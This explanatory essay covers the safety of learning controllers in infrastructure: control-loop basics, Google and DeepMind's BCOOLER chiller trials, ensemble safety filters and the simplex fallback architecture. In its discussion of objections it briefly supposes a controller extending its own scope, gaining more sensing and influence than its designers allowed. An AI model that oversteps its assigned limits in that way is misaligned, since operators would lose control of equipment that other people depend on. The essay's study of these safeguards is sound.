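# The safety of narrow learning controllers in critical infrastructure

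## What a narrow learning controller is, and the case for trusting one

A narrow learning controller is a machine that does one job in an industrial plant, such as setting the water temperature of a chiller or the valves of a distillation column, and gets better at that job by fitting its decision rule to data. In a conventional controller, engineers write the rule themselves. Power stations, waterworks, gas networks, chemical works and cooling plants have run under automatic control for decades, but a learned rule is new in that nobody wrote it and few people can read it. Whether operators can safely let such a rule run equipment that other people rely on depends largely on the machinery around it. A single water tank can illustrate most of that machinery.

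### A tank and its controllers

A small town might get its water from a tank that is 10 metres deep and overflows above that level. A sensor measures the level. A valve on the inlet pipe lets water in, and the town draws water out at a rate the operator does not choose. The valve is an actuator, a device that acts on the physical process. Pumps, motors and circuit breakers are also actuators. The operator picks a target level, called the setpoint, of say 7 metres. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a control loop in which a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which computes a command from the measurement and the setpoint, and an actuator carries out the command.

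Most loops of this kind use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If *e* is the gap between the setpoint and the measured level, the controller computes the valve opening *u* as

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The proportional term opens the valve further as the level falls. With a gain of 40 per cent per metre, a level half a metre too low adds 20 percentage points of opening. The integral term adds up past error, so it can hold the valve at the opening that matches the town's demand once the error is gone. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. The engineer tunes three gains and can explain what each one does. The controller's weakness is this tuning. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) notes that it becomes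 hard when the process is complex or changes over time.

The PID formula usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer close to the equipment. On a large site, a distributed control system connects many local controllers, and a supervisory computer sends them setpoints and collects their data. Loops can therefore be nested, so that the output of a slow outer loop becomes the setpoint of a fast inner one. NIST says the loops' cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

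Some plants add model predictive control (MPC) above the PID loops. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) gives the usual definition: the controller uses an internal model of the plant to compute the best sequence of commands over a fixed horizon, subject to the process limits, and sends only the first command. At the next step it measures again and repeats the calculation. Suppose the tank's water comes from a pumping station whose electricity is cheap at night. An MPC controller with a demand forecast would save money by filling the tank before dawn and letting the level fall through the day, while keeping every predicted level between, say, 4 and 8.5 metres.

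The tank also has two kinds of protection. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action when some condition holds. Here, the PLC shuts the inlet valve at 9 metres, whatever the PID formula yields. A safety instrumented system has its own level sensor, logic and shut-off valve, and closes that valve at 9.5 metres. Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level, a measure of how rarely they may fail when needed. According to NIST, safety instrumented systems are often independent of the ordinary controls, so that the protection still works if the controls fail. Designers used to separate the two physically as well, though some newer products let them exchange data.

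A learning controller usually belongs where the MPC controller sits, above the low-level loops. It issues a setpoint for the level, perhaps once an hour, and the PID loop still moves the valve. Bloor and colleagues also describe learning controllers that tune the PID gains, and a two-tier design in which a learning controller sets an economic schedule and an MPC controller beneath it keeps the plant within its limits. They say sequential learning is useful at the setpoint level when the plant and the prices change on similar timescales, as with a tank that takes hours to fill under a tariff that changes over hours. If the process settles much faster than prices change, the problem becomes a series of separate optimisations that simpler methods can solve.

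Government guidance describes a more cautious practice. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, place machine-learning models mainly in the operational layers of a plant and large language models mainly in the business network above them. Most of their examples for the operational layers are predictions, such as spotting a failing machine, forecasting maintenance or advising an operator. Lightweight models for load balancing on a local controller are among the closest examples to control. A machine that changes setpoints without a person approving each change has more autonomy than most of these uses.

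### Two ways to learn the job

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and score. At each step the controller reads the *state* of the plant: for the tank, the level, the hour, the tariff and the demand forecast. It then takes an *action*, which is a level setpoint for the next hour. An hour later it receives a *reward*, a single number, which here might be minus the hour's electricity bill, with a heavy deduction if the level has sunk below 4 metres. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a comparison of the two methods in home heating and cooling, writes as

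$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here *r* is the reward at each later step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The choice of γ affects how far ahead the controller plans. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a euro saved this time tomorrow counts for 79 cents today. With γ = 0.9 it counts for 8 cents, and the controller will place almost no value on filling the tank at night for tomorrow evening's peak.

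One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate *Q* of the return from taking each action in each state, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u') - Q(x,u)\right]$$

Suppose the estimate for "setpoint 8 metres at 2 a.m." is −200 euros. The controller tries it, the hour costs 3 euros, and the best estimate for the state it lands in is −190. The value implied by this trial is −3 + 0.99 × (−190), or −191.1. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −199.11. After very many such steps, the policy is to pick the action with the highest estimate. In a plant with too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Engineers call the procedure model-free because it uses no equation for the tank.

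The other main design learns a predictive model of the plant and uses search to choose commands. In *Sample-Efficient Online Control Policy Learning with Real-Time Recursive Model Updates* (2025), for example, a small batch of recorded data yields a first model, an MPC controller uses the model to compute each command, and new measurements keep correcting the model while the system runs. This design is easy to confuse with "model-based reinforcement learning", which also learns a model. But according to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), model-based reinforcement learning often uses the model only as a convenient source of training data for a policy, and errors in the model can then degrade the policy on the real system.

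The difference matters a lot for safety. With a learned model and search, the 8.5-metre limit is an explicit constraint in the optimisation problem that an engineer can read, and each command comes with a forecast that an engineer can check against what the tank then did. A trained policy is a network that turns measurements into a setpoint. The limit shaped its training through the reward but is not written in the network as a constraint. The policy runs faster because, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes, it moves computation from control time to training time. That speed can be decisive for a robot that must act within a tight control cycle, but it is worth almost nothing for a tank with one decision an hour. Better reasons to use a policy in slow plant are that nobody has a good model or that the optimisation is too hard to solve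 reliably. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) counts the freedom from an explicit plant model as the method's main advantage. *From Shadow to Light* (2025) warns that search over a learned model can also fail, because commands that look excellent on an inaccurate model can make the real system unstable.

### Four limits that make a controller task-bounded

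A learning controller is task-bounded when its designers have fixed four things about it.

The designers of a narrow learning controller fix its inputs. The tank controller receives the tank level, the time, a tariff and a forecast. It has no camera, no access to the operators' messages and no readings from the next town's network.

For the tank, the controller can command only one setpoint, between 5 and 8.5, once an hour. It has no write access to the PID gains, the interlock or the alarm thresholds. This limit is effective only if equipment outside the policy enforces it, such as a PLC that rejects any setpoint above 8.5.

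They fix the reward that the controller optimises, including the size of the deduction for low water, and the discount factor. A controller that could rewrite its own reward would have no fixed task.

Engineers also set when the controller updates and what data it learns from, and practice varies most on this point. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* sets out the choices. Learning online, by acting on the real building, is often impractical because early exploration puts safety and comfort at risk. Learning offline from a fixed dataset avoids that risk but may produce a mediocre policy. A compromise is to learn offline first and then refine the policy in service. The strictest option is a frozen policy, which never changes in service and is replaced as a whole. At the other end of the range, the model in *Sample-Efficient Online Control Policy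 Learning with Real-Time Recursive Model Updates* updates continuously.

Whether a learning controller is task-bounded depends on how it is installed. The same Q-learning code would fail the test if it had write access to the whole control network. Most assistants that use a large language model to operate software tools would also fail, because their inputs are open-ended text and nobody can specify the range of their commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC treat large language models separately and conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, their term for the computers that monitor and drive physical equipment.

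### What makes the infrastructure critical

NIST reproduces the US government's list of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. They include energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, dams, nuclear plants and transport and, less obviously, commercial facilities, food and agriculture, and information technology. The sector a control loop belongs to is a poor guide to how much harm its failure could do. A village water tank and a city's chlorine dosing are both in the water sector, and a chiller may cool an office or the computers that run a hospital's records.

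Systems run by other people depend on these sectors, so a failure in one can spread widely even if no one makes a large mistake. NIST describes a plausible example. A microwave link fails in a power grid's communications network, and the control centre can no longer monitor or command part of its equipment. A large generating unit goes offline, a transmission substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes blackouts over a wide area. Oil and gas production, refineries, water treatment, wastewater collection and pipelines then falter for lack of electricity.

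A recommendation system is also a learning machine that optimises a number, and companies have let such systems learn from live users for years. If one suggests a dull film, the viewer loses an evening and the system can try again at the next request. Bad recommendations can do serious harm in bulk, but each error does little harm by itself, and the company can withdraw the model overnight. In a physical plant, the effects of an error can continue after the controller stops. Water keeps rising while the software restarts, and restoring the earlier policy does not repair a ruptured vessel. The people downstream also never chose to take part in the experiment. Switching everything off is not always safe either, because a shut-off valve that stops a tank from overflowing will leave the town without water if it stays shut.

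### The case for trust

The argument that a narrow learning controller can nonetheless run such plant has five premises.

1. The controller commands few actuators, each over a known range.
2. Its objective is a quantity that instruments measure.
3. Engineers know the plant's physics well enough to bound what any permitted command can do.
4. A conventional fallback controller can take over at any moment.
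5. Independent protection, with its own sensors and actuators, acts whatever the controller commands.

It follows, supporters would say, that a bad policy can waste energy or spoil output but cannot drive the plant into a dangerous state.

The tank fits this very well. If its floor area is 100 square metres and its inlet passes at most 100 cubic metres an hour, the level can rise by no more than a metre an hour, even when the town draws nothing. An overflow is at least ninety minutes away when the level is at 8.5 metres, the highest setpoint the learning controller may issue, and both the interlock and the shut-off valve act before then. If operators distrust the learning controller, they can disconnect it and let the PID loop hold 7 metres as it did before, though the electricity bill will be larger. They can also see from the bill each month whether the learning controller is doing its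 job, whereas there is no comparable measure of whether a general-purpose assistant has been helpful.

The conclusion does not depend on the policy being good, which is a strength because the evidence on learned policies by themselves is not reassuring. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) tested trained policies on a schedule of three setpoints, one of them outside the training range, and the plain reinforcement-learning policy tracked poorly when it had to generalise. A version with a PID structure built into the policy did better, and also beat a PID controller with fixed gains. Bloor and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee stability, and that its usual way of handling constraints satisfies them only in expectation. A policy could flood the street one day in two hundred and still satisfy such a constraint, if the threshold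 allows it. Bloor and colleagues reasonably call this typically insufficient for engineering systems.

The case therefore depends mainly on the fallback controller and the independent protection, which the other premises make feasible. The premises also weaken as plants grow. Bloor and colleagues report that a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. A chemical works with several linked units has more. The physics is still known in the textbook sense, but there is no easy equivalent of the ninety-minute calculation that settled the matter for the tank. Even for the tank, the inlet pipe limits only how fast the level can rise. A burst main can empty the tank at a rate that the inlet equations don't predict, and the shut-off valve doesn't protect against that.

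CISA and ASD's ACSC accept part of the argument. They want a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation, which makes the fourth premise a requirement. But they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices. A human check is easy for hourly setpoints but may be impossible for faster loops, since NIST observes that people cannot always meet the timing that automatic control demands.

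The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a more general argument for narrow systems in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the great danger of AI comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). He calls for a halt to systems that have all three at a high level, and for building controllable tools instead. The Future of Life Institute uses the same three properties to sort AI systems into tiers of risk, with stricter standards for the higher tiers. A narrow system in Aguirre's sense learns one task or a small family of them and needs retraining for anything else, and the tank controller is about as narrow as a learning machine can be.

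A plant controller can still be risky under Aguirre's scheme. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, puts systems with one strong property among the least problematic, and holds that systems with two carry higher risk and need major efforts to manage. A controller that acts around the clock without approval has autonomy. If it also beats the best human operator at its one task, which is the usual reason for buying it, it has two of the three properties. Aguirre adds that tools are not inherently safe, only not inherently unsafe, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. For any system that acts autonomously, he asks for a guarantee that limits its scope of action, stated as a probability with a reason to believe it. His argument gives grounds to think that a tank controller will not escape human control altogether, but it does not establish how likely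 the tank is to overflow, only that someone should supply a probability.

Operators already use learning controllers in real plants, so the case for trusting them is not purely theoretical. Two objections remain. The first is scope extension. More information and more influence help with almost any objective (the literature calls these instrumental goals), so a controller that optimises hard enough might come to sense, influence or optimise more than its designers intended. If that can happen, the four limits might no longer hold a year after installation.

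The other objection is that even if the limits hold, they are not enough. A series of commands that are each permitted can still cause harm if a sensor is faulty, a pump is ageing, or the reward leaves out something that matters. Aguirre himself holds that learned systems reach well-defined goals by means that no one can reliably predict.

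## How limits on commands and predicted outcomes work: a chiller controller step by step

Both objections are easier to judge against a real controller than an imaginary tank. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, tested a learning controller called BCOOLER on two working cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its algorithm and settings and, at greater length, what went wrong. The case is early but unusually well documented. The stakes were fairly low because both plants cooled buildings, where a mistake will usually make people uncomfortable well before it hurts anyone.

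### The plant and the problem

A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. Its chillers are large refrigeration machines that take heat from the water returning from the building and pass it to a separate loop of condenser water. Cooling towers outside then release the heat, mostly by evaporation. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the compressors and use the outside air to cool the water, which is called free cooling. One of the two test plants served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

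A plant can save energy by balancing the work of its cooling towers and chillers. Running the towers harder uses more power, but it sends colder condenser water to the chillers, which then use less. The best balance shifts with the weather, the load and the number of machines running. Before the trial, both plants ran on hand-written rules called the sequence of operations, which held the condenser-water setpoint constant. These rules stayed in place as the fallback controller. BCOOLER set a lower setpoint on average, and lower setpoints were associated with lower total power.

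The designers fixed all four things that make a controller task-bounded. They chose 50 of the 176 available measurements as BCOOLER's inputs, gave it 12 commands to issue, set its objective as using less electricity, and scheduled it to retrain every day on newly collected data. The algorithm descends from the one Google used in its own data centres, which *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) introduced to the public.

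Luo and colleagues write the job as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \quad \text{and} \quad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

The reward *r* is the negative of the electricity the plant uses in a five-minute step, so the policy π with the highest expected return is the one expected to use the least. The action constraint requires each command *a* to lie between *x* and *y*. The state constraint requires *c* to stay at or below a limit *u*, where *c* summarizes what a sensor will read over the next few steps, such as the highest water temperature. In the trials, the controller looked only three steps (15 minutes) ahead and did not discount. Luo and colleagues say that building managers understand a fixed window more easily than a discount factor.

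### One five-minute cycle

A cycle starts when the building management system delivers the 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. The software can fill a short gap in a reading with a recent value. The controller then has about a minute to decide.

The controller decides by generating many candidates, each a complete set of 12 commands, and scoring them all. Seven of the commands are continuous, such as a chiller temperature between 40 and 52°F (roughly 4 to 11°C) or a condenser-water flow between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute. The other five are whole numbers, such as how many cooling towers to run. At one of the sites, allowing only four values for each continuous command would give 4⁷ × 432 combinations, or about 7 million. The controller avoids building most of these by adding one command at a time and dropping a partial combination as soon as it breaks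 an action constraint. It also samples mostly small changes from the current settings, with a few large ones. This leaves around 100,000 candidates. If there are more, the controller discards some at random.

Ten neural networks then score every candidate. Each network takes the 50 measurements and the 12 commands and predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with one value for each of the 24 state constraints. The training data are easy to produce. For each past moment, the software looks up the plant's average power over the following 15 minutes and the highest or lowest reading of each limited sensor in that time. Q-learning, which corrects its estimates partly with other estimates, would have been awkward here because it handles maxima and minima badly and would have needed a large search for each update.

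The ten networks share one design, but they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ. For each candidate *a* the software computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions, and keeps the candidate only if every state constraint passes the test

$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

The engineers choose α, which was 1 in the trials. The more the networks disagree about a candidate, the further its predicted value must stay from the limit. For a lower limit, such as a minimum flow, the prediction must stay above the limit by the margin.

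Among the candidates that pass the filter, the controller normally picks the one with the lowest pessimistic power estimate, μ + ασ. In 5 per cent of cycles it explores instead, treating disagreement as a bonus and drawing a candidate at random, with better odds for those that might use little power. A full day has 288 cycles, so the controller issues about 14 exploratory commands, which provide new data for the next retraining. Exploration uses the same filtered list, so these commands must pass the same test on the state constraints.

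Finally, the command goes to the building management system, which has its own safety checks and may change the command before it reaches the equipment.

BCOOLER's policy is the whole procedure of generating, filtering and picking candidate commands. Its developers call it reinforcement learning, but it has no trained network that maps measurements straight to commands. Luo and colleagues chose this design because they found it hard to build a policy network whose outputs would respect so many limits. Engineers can also read the limits and check each forecast, as they can with search over a learned model of the tank. BCOOLER's limits are in a configuration file.

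### An invented example

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, α = 1, and three candidates have already passed the action constraints. The figure after each ± sign is the standard deviation of the ten predictions.

| Candidate | Power (kW) | Highest water temperature (°F) | Temperature plus margin | Power plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 ± 10 | 44 ± 2 | 46 | 490 | Rejected |
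| B | 500 ± 40 | 43 ± 1 | 44 | 540 | Permitted |
| C | 520 ± 5 | 43 ± 0.5 | 43.5 | 525 | Chosen |

Candidate A has the lowest predicted power use, and its mean predicted temperature is within the limit, but it fails because the networks' predictions of how warm the water will get differ too much. B and C both pass. B's mean predicted power use is lower than C's, but its power forecast is so uncertain that its pessimistic estimate is 540 kW, against 525 kW for C, so the controller sends C.

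In an exploratory cycle, B would rank ahead of C instead of behind it, because B's optimistic power estimate is 500 − 40 = 460 kW and C's is 515 kW. With the weighting that Luo and colleagues report, applied to these invented units, the controller would draw B about 63 per cent of the time and would still exclude A.

The result depends heavily on α, even when the plant and the networks stay the same. At α = 0.5, A's temperature plus margin is exactly 45, so A passes, and its pessimistic power estimate of 485 kW is the lowest. If the true errors followed a bell curve with the same spread as the networks' disagreement, a candidate right at the edge of the test would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time at α = 1 and about 2 per cent at α = 2. A cautious engineer might prefer 2, but a larger α also removes more candidates, and a large enough α removes all of them.

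### What the controller can guarantee

The 59 action constraints are limits on numbers already in the computer's memory, so checking that a chiller setpoint is no higher than 52°F requires no knowledge of the weather, the chiller or the building. If the code and the list of limits are correct, BCOOLER cannot recommend a forbidden command, however badly its networks have learned.

The 24 state constraints apply to future sensor readings. The water temperature in ten minutes depends on the command, but also on changes in sunlight, a conference hall filling up, or scale inside a heat exchanger. Luo and colleagues say it may be impossible to guarantee that such limits will hold, so they designed a weaker guarantee that the limits will hold if the predictions are correct. They considered adding a penalty for each violation to the reward, but found it very hard to get anyone to specify penalty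 values. They could accept the weaker guarantee because the buildings tolerated a small amount of violation. A plant where one violation could burst a vessel would need protection that does not depend on predictions.

At one of the plants, sensor drift caused a mismatch between the commanded temperature and the measured outcome. A temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the supply sensor measured the water at 43°F. The state constraint applied to the supply sensor, with a limit of 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, and the supply sensor then read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as one of the improvements the controller discovered, and it saved energy without breaking the limit as defined. But its safety depends on the supply sensor being accurate. If that was the sensor that had drifted, the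 building was getting water at 47°F, and every check in the software would still have passed.

Some state constraints were hard even to write down. One temperature limit was defined by nested minimums and maximums of other measurements and of values that the managers set and might change. Other constraints required planning much further ahead than 15 minutes. To protect the machines, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off meant knowing that the rest could carry the load for that long. The engineers took this decision away from the networks and wrote rules for how many chillers to run. The order in which chillers took turns could change only every few weeks, and BCOOLER did not control it in the live trials. Rules written by people thus governed the decisions with the longest-lasting consequences, so the safety record cannot be credited to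 the learned part alone.

### How much the networks' agreement is worth

The controller's handling of state constraints depends on σ, which measures only how much the predictions of ten networks of the same design differ after training on the same data. Luo and colleagues expect the difference to be small for commands that are common in the data and larger for rare ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also presents ensembles as a practical response to error in a learned model. Unfamiliar commands should have a wider margin, and using σ is an easy way to provide it.

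The networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that members which converge to similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. It advises against reading the spread as a calibrated error interval. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further. When an ensemble trains once on a fixed dataset, the paper attributes the spread to the random starting weights, at a scale set by a training parameter. If so, σ could be much too small or much too large for reasons unrelated to the chiller. The 16 per cent in the invented example holds only if σ matches the real errors, which nobody can assume.

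Searching makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 candidates would make the water too warm, and that the test catches 99 per cent of them. Ten bad candidates pass. Because warmer water takes less energy to produce, those ten are likely to rank near the top, so a test that misses 1 per cent of bad candidates may be wrong about the chosen command far more than 1 per cent of the time. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the general effect, known as the optimiser's curse, in which the option that looks best among many uncertain ones tends to be worse than its estimate.

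Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove how bad this can get with a small geometric example. Decisions are points (*u*, *v*) in a unit square. The real limit is *u* + *v* ≤ 1, but a model has learned the limit *v* ≤ 1, so it is wrong by *u* at every point. An engineer tests the model on random points and adds a margin of 0.9, which covers the error at 90 per cent of them and tightens the learned limit to *v* ≤ 0.1. An optimiser whose objective rewards large *v* goes to the edge *v* = 0.1, and the rest of the objective sends it to one of the two ends of that edge. The decision at *u* = 0 is within the real limit, but at *u* = 1 the sum is 1.1, which exceeds it. If prices always favour *u* = 1, every decision violates the real limit, even though the margin covers the error at 90 per cent of random points.

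In their experiments, which included designing water networks and operating a reactor, a margin that covered about 90 per cent of random inputs covered as few as 17 per cent of the decisions the optimiser returned. They also note that averaging an ensemble gives no statistical guarantee about the returned decision.

BCOOLER differs from the geometric example in two ways that probably help. Its margin widens where the networks disagree, instead of staying the same everywhere. It also retrained on the results of its own commands, so its data came to include the kind of decision it tended to make. But Luo and colleagues describe times when it raised the supply temperature as high as the limit allowed, which is where errors matter most.

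Thind and colleagues propose setting the margin by checking a sample of the decisions the optimiser returns. They prove that margins certified this way keep the violation rate below a chosen target with high probability. The check can use a simulator, but BCOOLER's engineers had no accurate simulator of the plant. They could in principle have used the plant itself, because every command produces a measured outcome within 15 minutes. But the certificate applies only to one fixed procedure, and BCOOLER's networks changed every day.

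### What broke

The most instructive fault was that the networks' predictions often did not change at all when the engineers varied the commands. The cause was the historical data, which covered less than a year of operation under the conventional controller. That controller always did the same thing in the same conditions, and many of its commands never changed. A network could therefore score well on the usual measure of prediction error by predicting power and temperature from the measurements alone.

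A model that predicts the same temperature for every candidate command is close to useless to a controller that chooses by comparing predicted effects. It would also have disabled the safety test, because the filter would pass every candidate or none. Disagreement among the ten networks in the ensemble would have been a poor alarm, since networks trained on the same static commands can easily all leave the commands out of their predictions.

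The engineers responded by writing tests for the model's predictions. They consulted cooling experts and studied the records to draw up a few dozen expected relationships. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a load of around 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. Raising or lowering a chiller's setpoint by half a degree should change the power by a known amount. Each test changed one command in a recorded situation, held everything else fixed, and compared the predicted change with the expected one. An average over all the tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

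For the networks to pass, the engineers had to limit the inputs for each group of predictions to the few measurements and commands that mattered to it. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected power. To fix this, the engineers trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation and discarded the conventional controller's records, which were about ten times as plentiful. Exploration, which looks like the riskiest part of the design, therefore also supplied the data from which the networks could learn the effects of commands.

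The engineers found sensors that were stuck on one value, sensors that jumped, readings that were physically implausible, and readings in different units from the limits they were checked against. A units mismatch can make a correct safety check meaningless. Automatic checks caught many faults during live control, but engineers found others only by watching the controller closely or seeing that it had lost control of the plant. The plant that the model described also changed. Chillers lose efficiency over months as their heat exchangers foul, and regain it at once after cleaning. Recalibrating a sensor also shifts its readings suddenly.

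Building managers can tell at once whether something is wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every such condition in advance, let alone as inequalities. They wrote the list for BCOOLER with Trane and the engineers, and the limits interacted in ways that nobody had foreseen. In some cycles, the combined limits ruled out every command. At other times, they kept BCOOLER from taking actions that the conventional controller took and that BCOOLER would otherwise have taken too. Trane and the engineers traced these conflicts and relaxed the limits involved.

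Nearly all the errors of this kind that Luo and colleagues describe are limits that were too strict, perhaps because those are easier to find. If the limits rule out every candidate command, the controller stops. If they rule out a sensible command, a comparison with the old rules shows it. A missing limit produces no such signal. The controller keeps running and can issue commands that the limit would have ruled out, so the omission may go unnoticed until conditions arise in which it matters.

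When something went wrong, control returned to the conventional rules. These ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's recommendations took effect only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. The system took control away automatically if BCOOLER violated a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a command, whether because of a bug or conflicting limits. The engineers or Trane could also disable it by hand if its recommendations worried them, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. This arrangement suits a cooling plant because the conventional rules had already been running the buildings and were safe to return to.

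### What the trials measured

Energy savings in a building are hard to measure because cool weather also reduces energy use. At each site, Luo and colleagues ran a trial of about three months in which BCOOLER and the conventional rules controlled the chillers on alternate days. They excluded the two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not be attributed to the other. They then grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

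BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the conventional rules at one site and about 13 per cent less at the other. The comparison was fair because the engineers had tuned those rules before the trial. The savings grew over time, perhaps because the networks had more data, but perhaps because of software fixes or cooler autumn weather. The engineers had only one plant per site and a few months, so they could not run two versions side by side, and nobody knows how much any single safeguard or repair contributed.

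The size of BCOOLER's savings is believable. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests in buildings and judged that 71 per cent used methods that might give unreliable estimates. The tests they trusted showed average cost savings of 13 per cent in commercial buildings. BCOOLER's savings are of the same order, although they are in energy rather than cost.

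Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER kept to the state constraints most of the time and that, at one of the sites, it violated them about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them until the engineers and Trane revised them. This is decent evidence that BCOOLER did not achieve its savings by ignoring the limits. It is weaker evidence about rare or severe failures. The violation rate does not measure how far a temperature went over its limit or for how long. An automatic switch could also remove BCOOLER from control after a serious violation, so the rate does not show how often it would have gone wrong without that switch.

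The trials also tested the controller least in the conditions where a cooling plant has the least spare capacity. They took place largely between seasons, when temperatures vary but extremes are uncommon. BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather at low load, and less when heat and load were high. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because machines near full capacity leave the controller few options. They take the varied weather as a sign that the controller would do well across the year. That inference is reasonable for energy savings but weaker for safety, because a plant near capacity is also less able to recover from a bad command.

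### Work that followed

The same group's published follow-ups used simulation. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provided a simulated cooling facility for testing controllers, the kind of tool the live trials had lacked. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) gave slow and fast decisions to separate learning agents, whereas BCOOLER had used hand-written rules for the slow ones. They report energy savings in a simulated plant, with the chillers kept within safe bounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still classes the BCOOLER evidence as two live field experiments, short of a broad and durable rollout.

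Related commercial work went further in real plants. According to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*, the company's founders in 2019 included Jim Gao, who had worked on controlling Google's data-centre cooling, and a former DeepMind engineer. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes a controller at a Pennsylvania site where cooling keeps vaccine production at the right temperature. For the first month, in 2021, staff reviewed every recommendation and entered the setpoints themselves, and Phaidra reports savings of 16.2 per cent at one chiller plant. By the end of 2022, separate controllers were running all four of the site's plants without that review for 84 per cent of the time on average, and operators could take back control when needed.

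These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but Phaidra and Merck acknowledge that the savings across the four plants were smaller than in the first demonstration. They attribute this to the plants sharing one loop of chilled water while each controller optimised its own part. In early 2023 they added a fifth controller to divide the load among the other four.

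## How an independent mechanism overrides an unsafe command

BCOOLER's limits on future temperatures depended on the same networks that ranked its commands, so an error in what a network had learned could affect both the choice of command and the check on it. Many engineers prefer to put the check in a separate mechanism that would work equally well if the learned policy picked its commands at random. They call this a safety filter, or run-time assurance. It takes in the state of the plant and the command the learning controller has chosen, and passes on either that command or a safer one. The filter's guarantees depend on a few assumptions about the plant, and the water tank shows how each of them can fail. Until the end of this section, the tank has no interlock and no independent shut-off valve, so the filter is its only protection.

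### A simple controller that can take over in time

The best-known design of this kind, the simplex architecture, was made for upgrading control software while the plant keeps running, not for machine learning. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) demonstrated it on a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

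The simplex architecture has three parts (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*). An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks and cannot be fully verified, runs the plant most of the time. A baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it will keep the plant within its limits from a known set of starting states, called the recoverable region. Switching logic monitors the plant and gives control to the baseline controller when the plant is about to leave that region.

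Lui Sha, who worked on the original Simplex design, gave the idea its slogan in the title of a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation describes Simplex as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. A fast, unverified program runs alongside a slow, verified one, and a checker confirms in one pass that the fast program's output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting instead.

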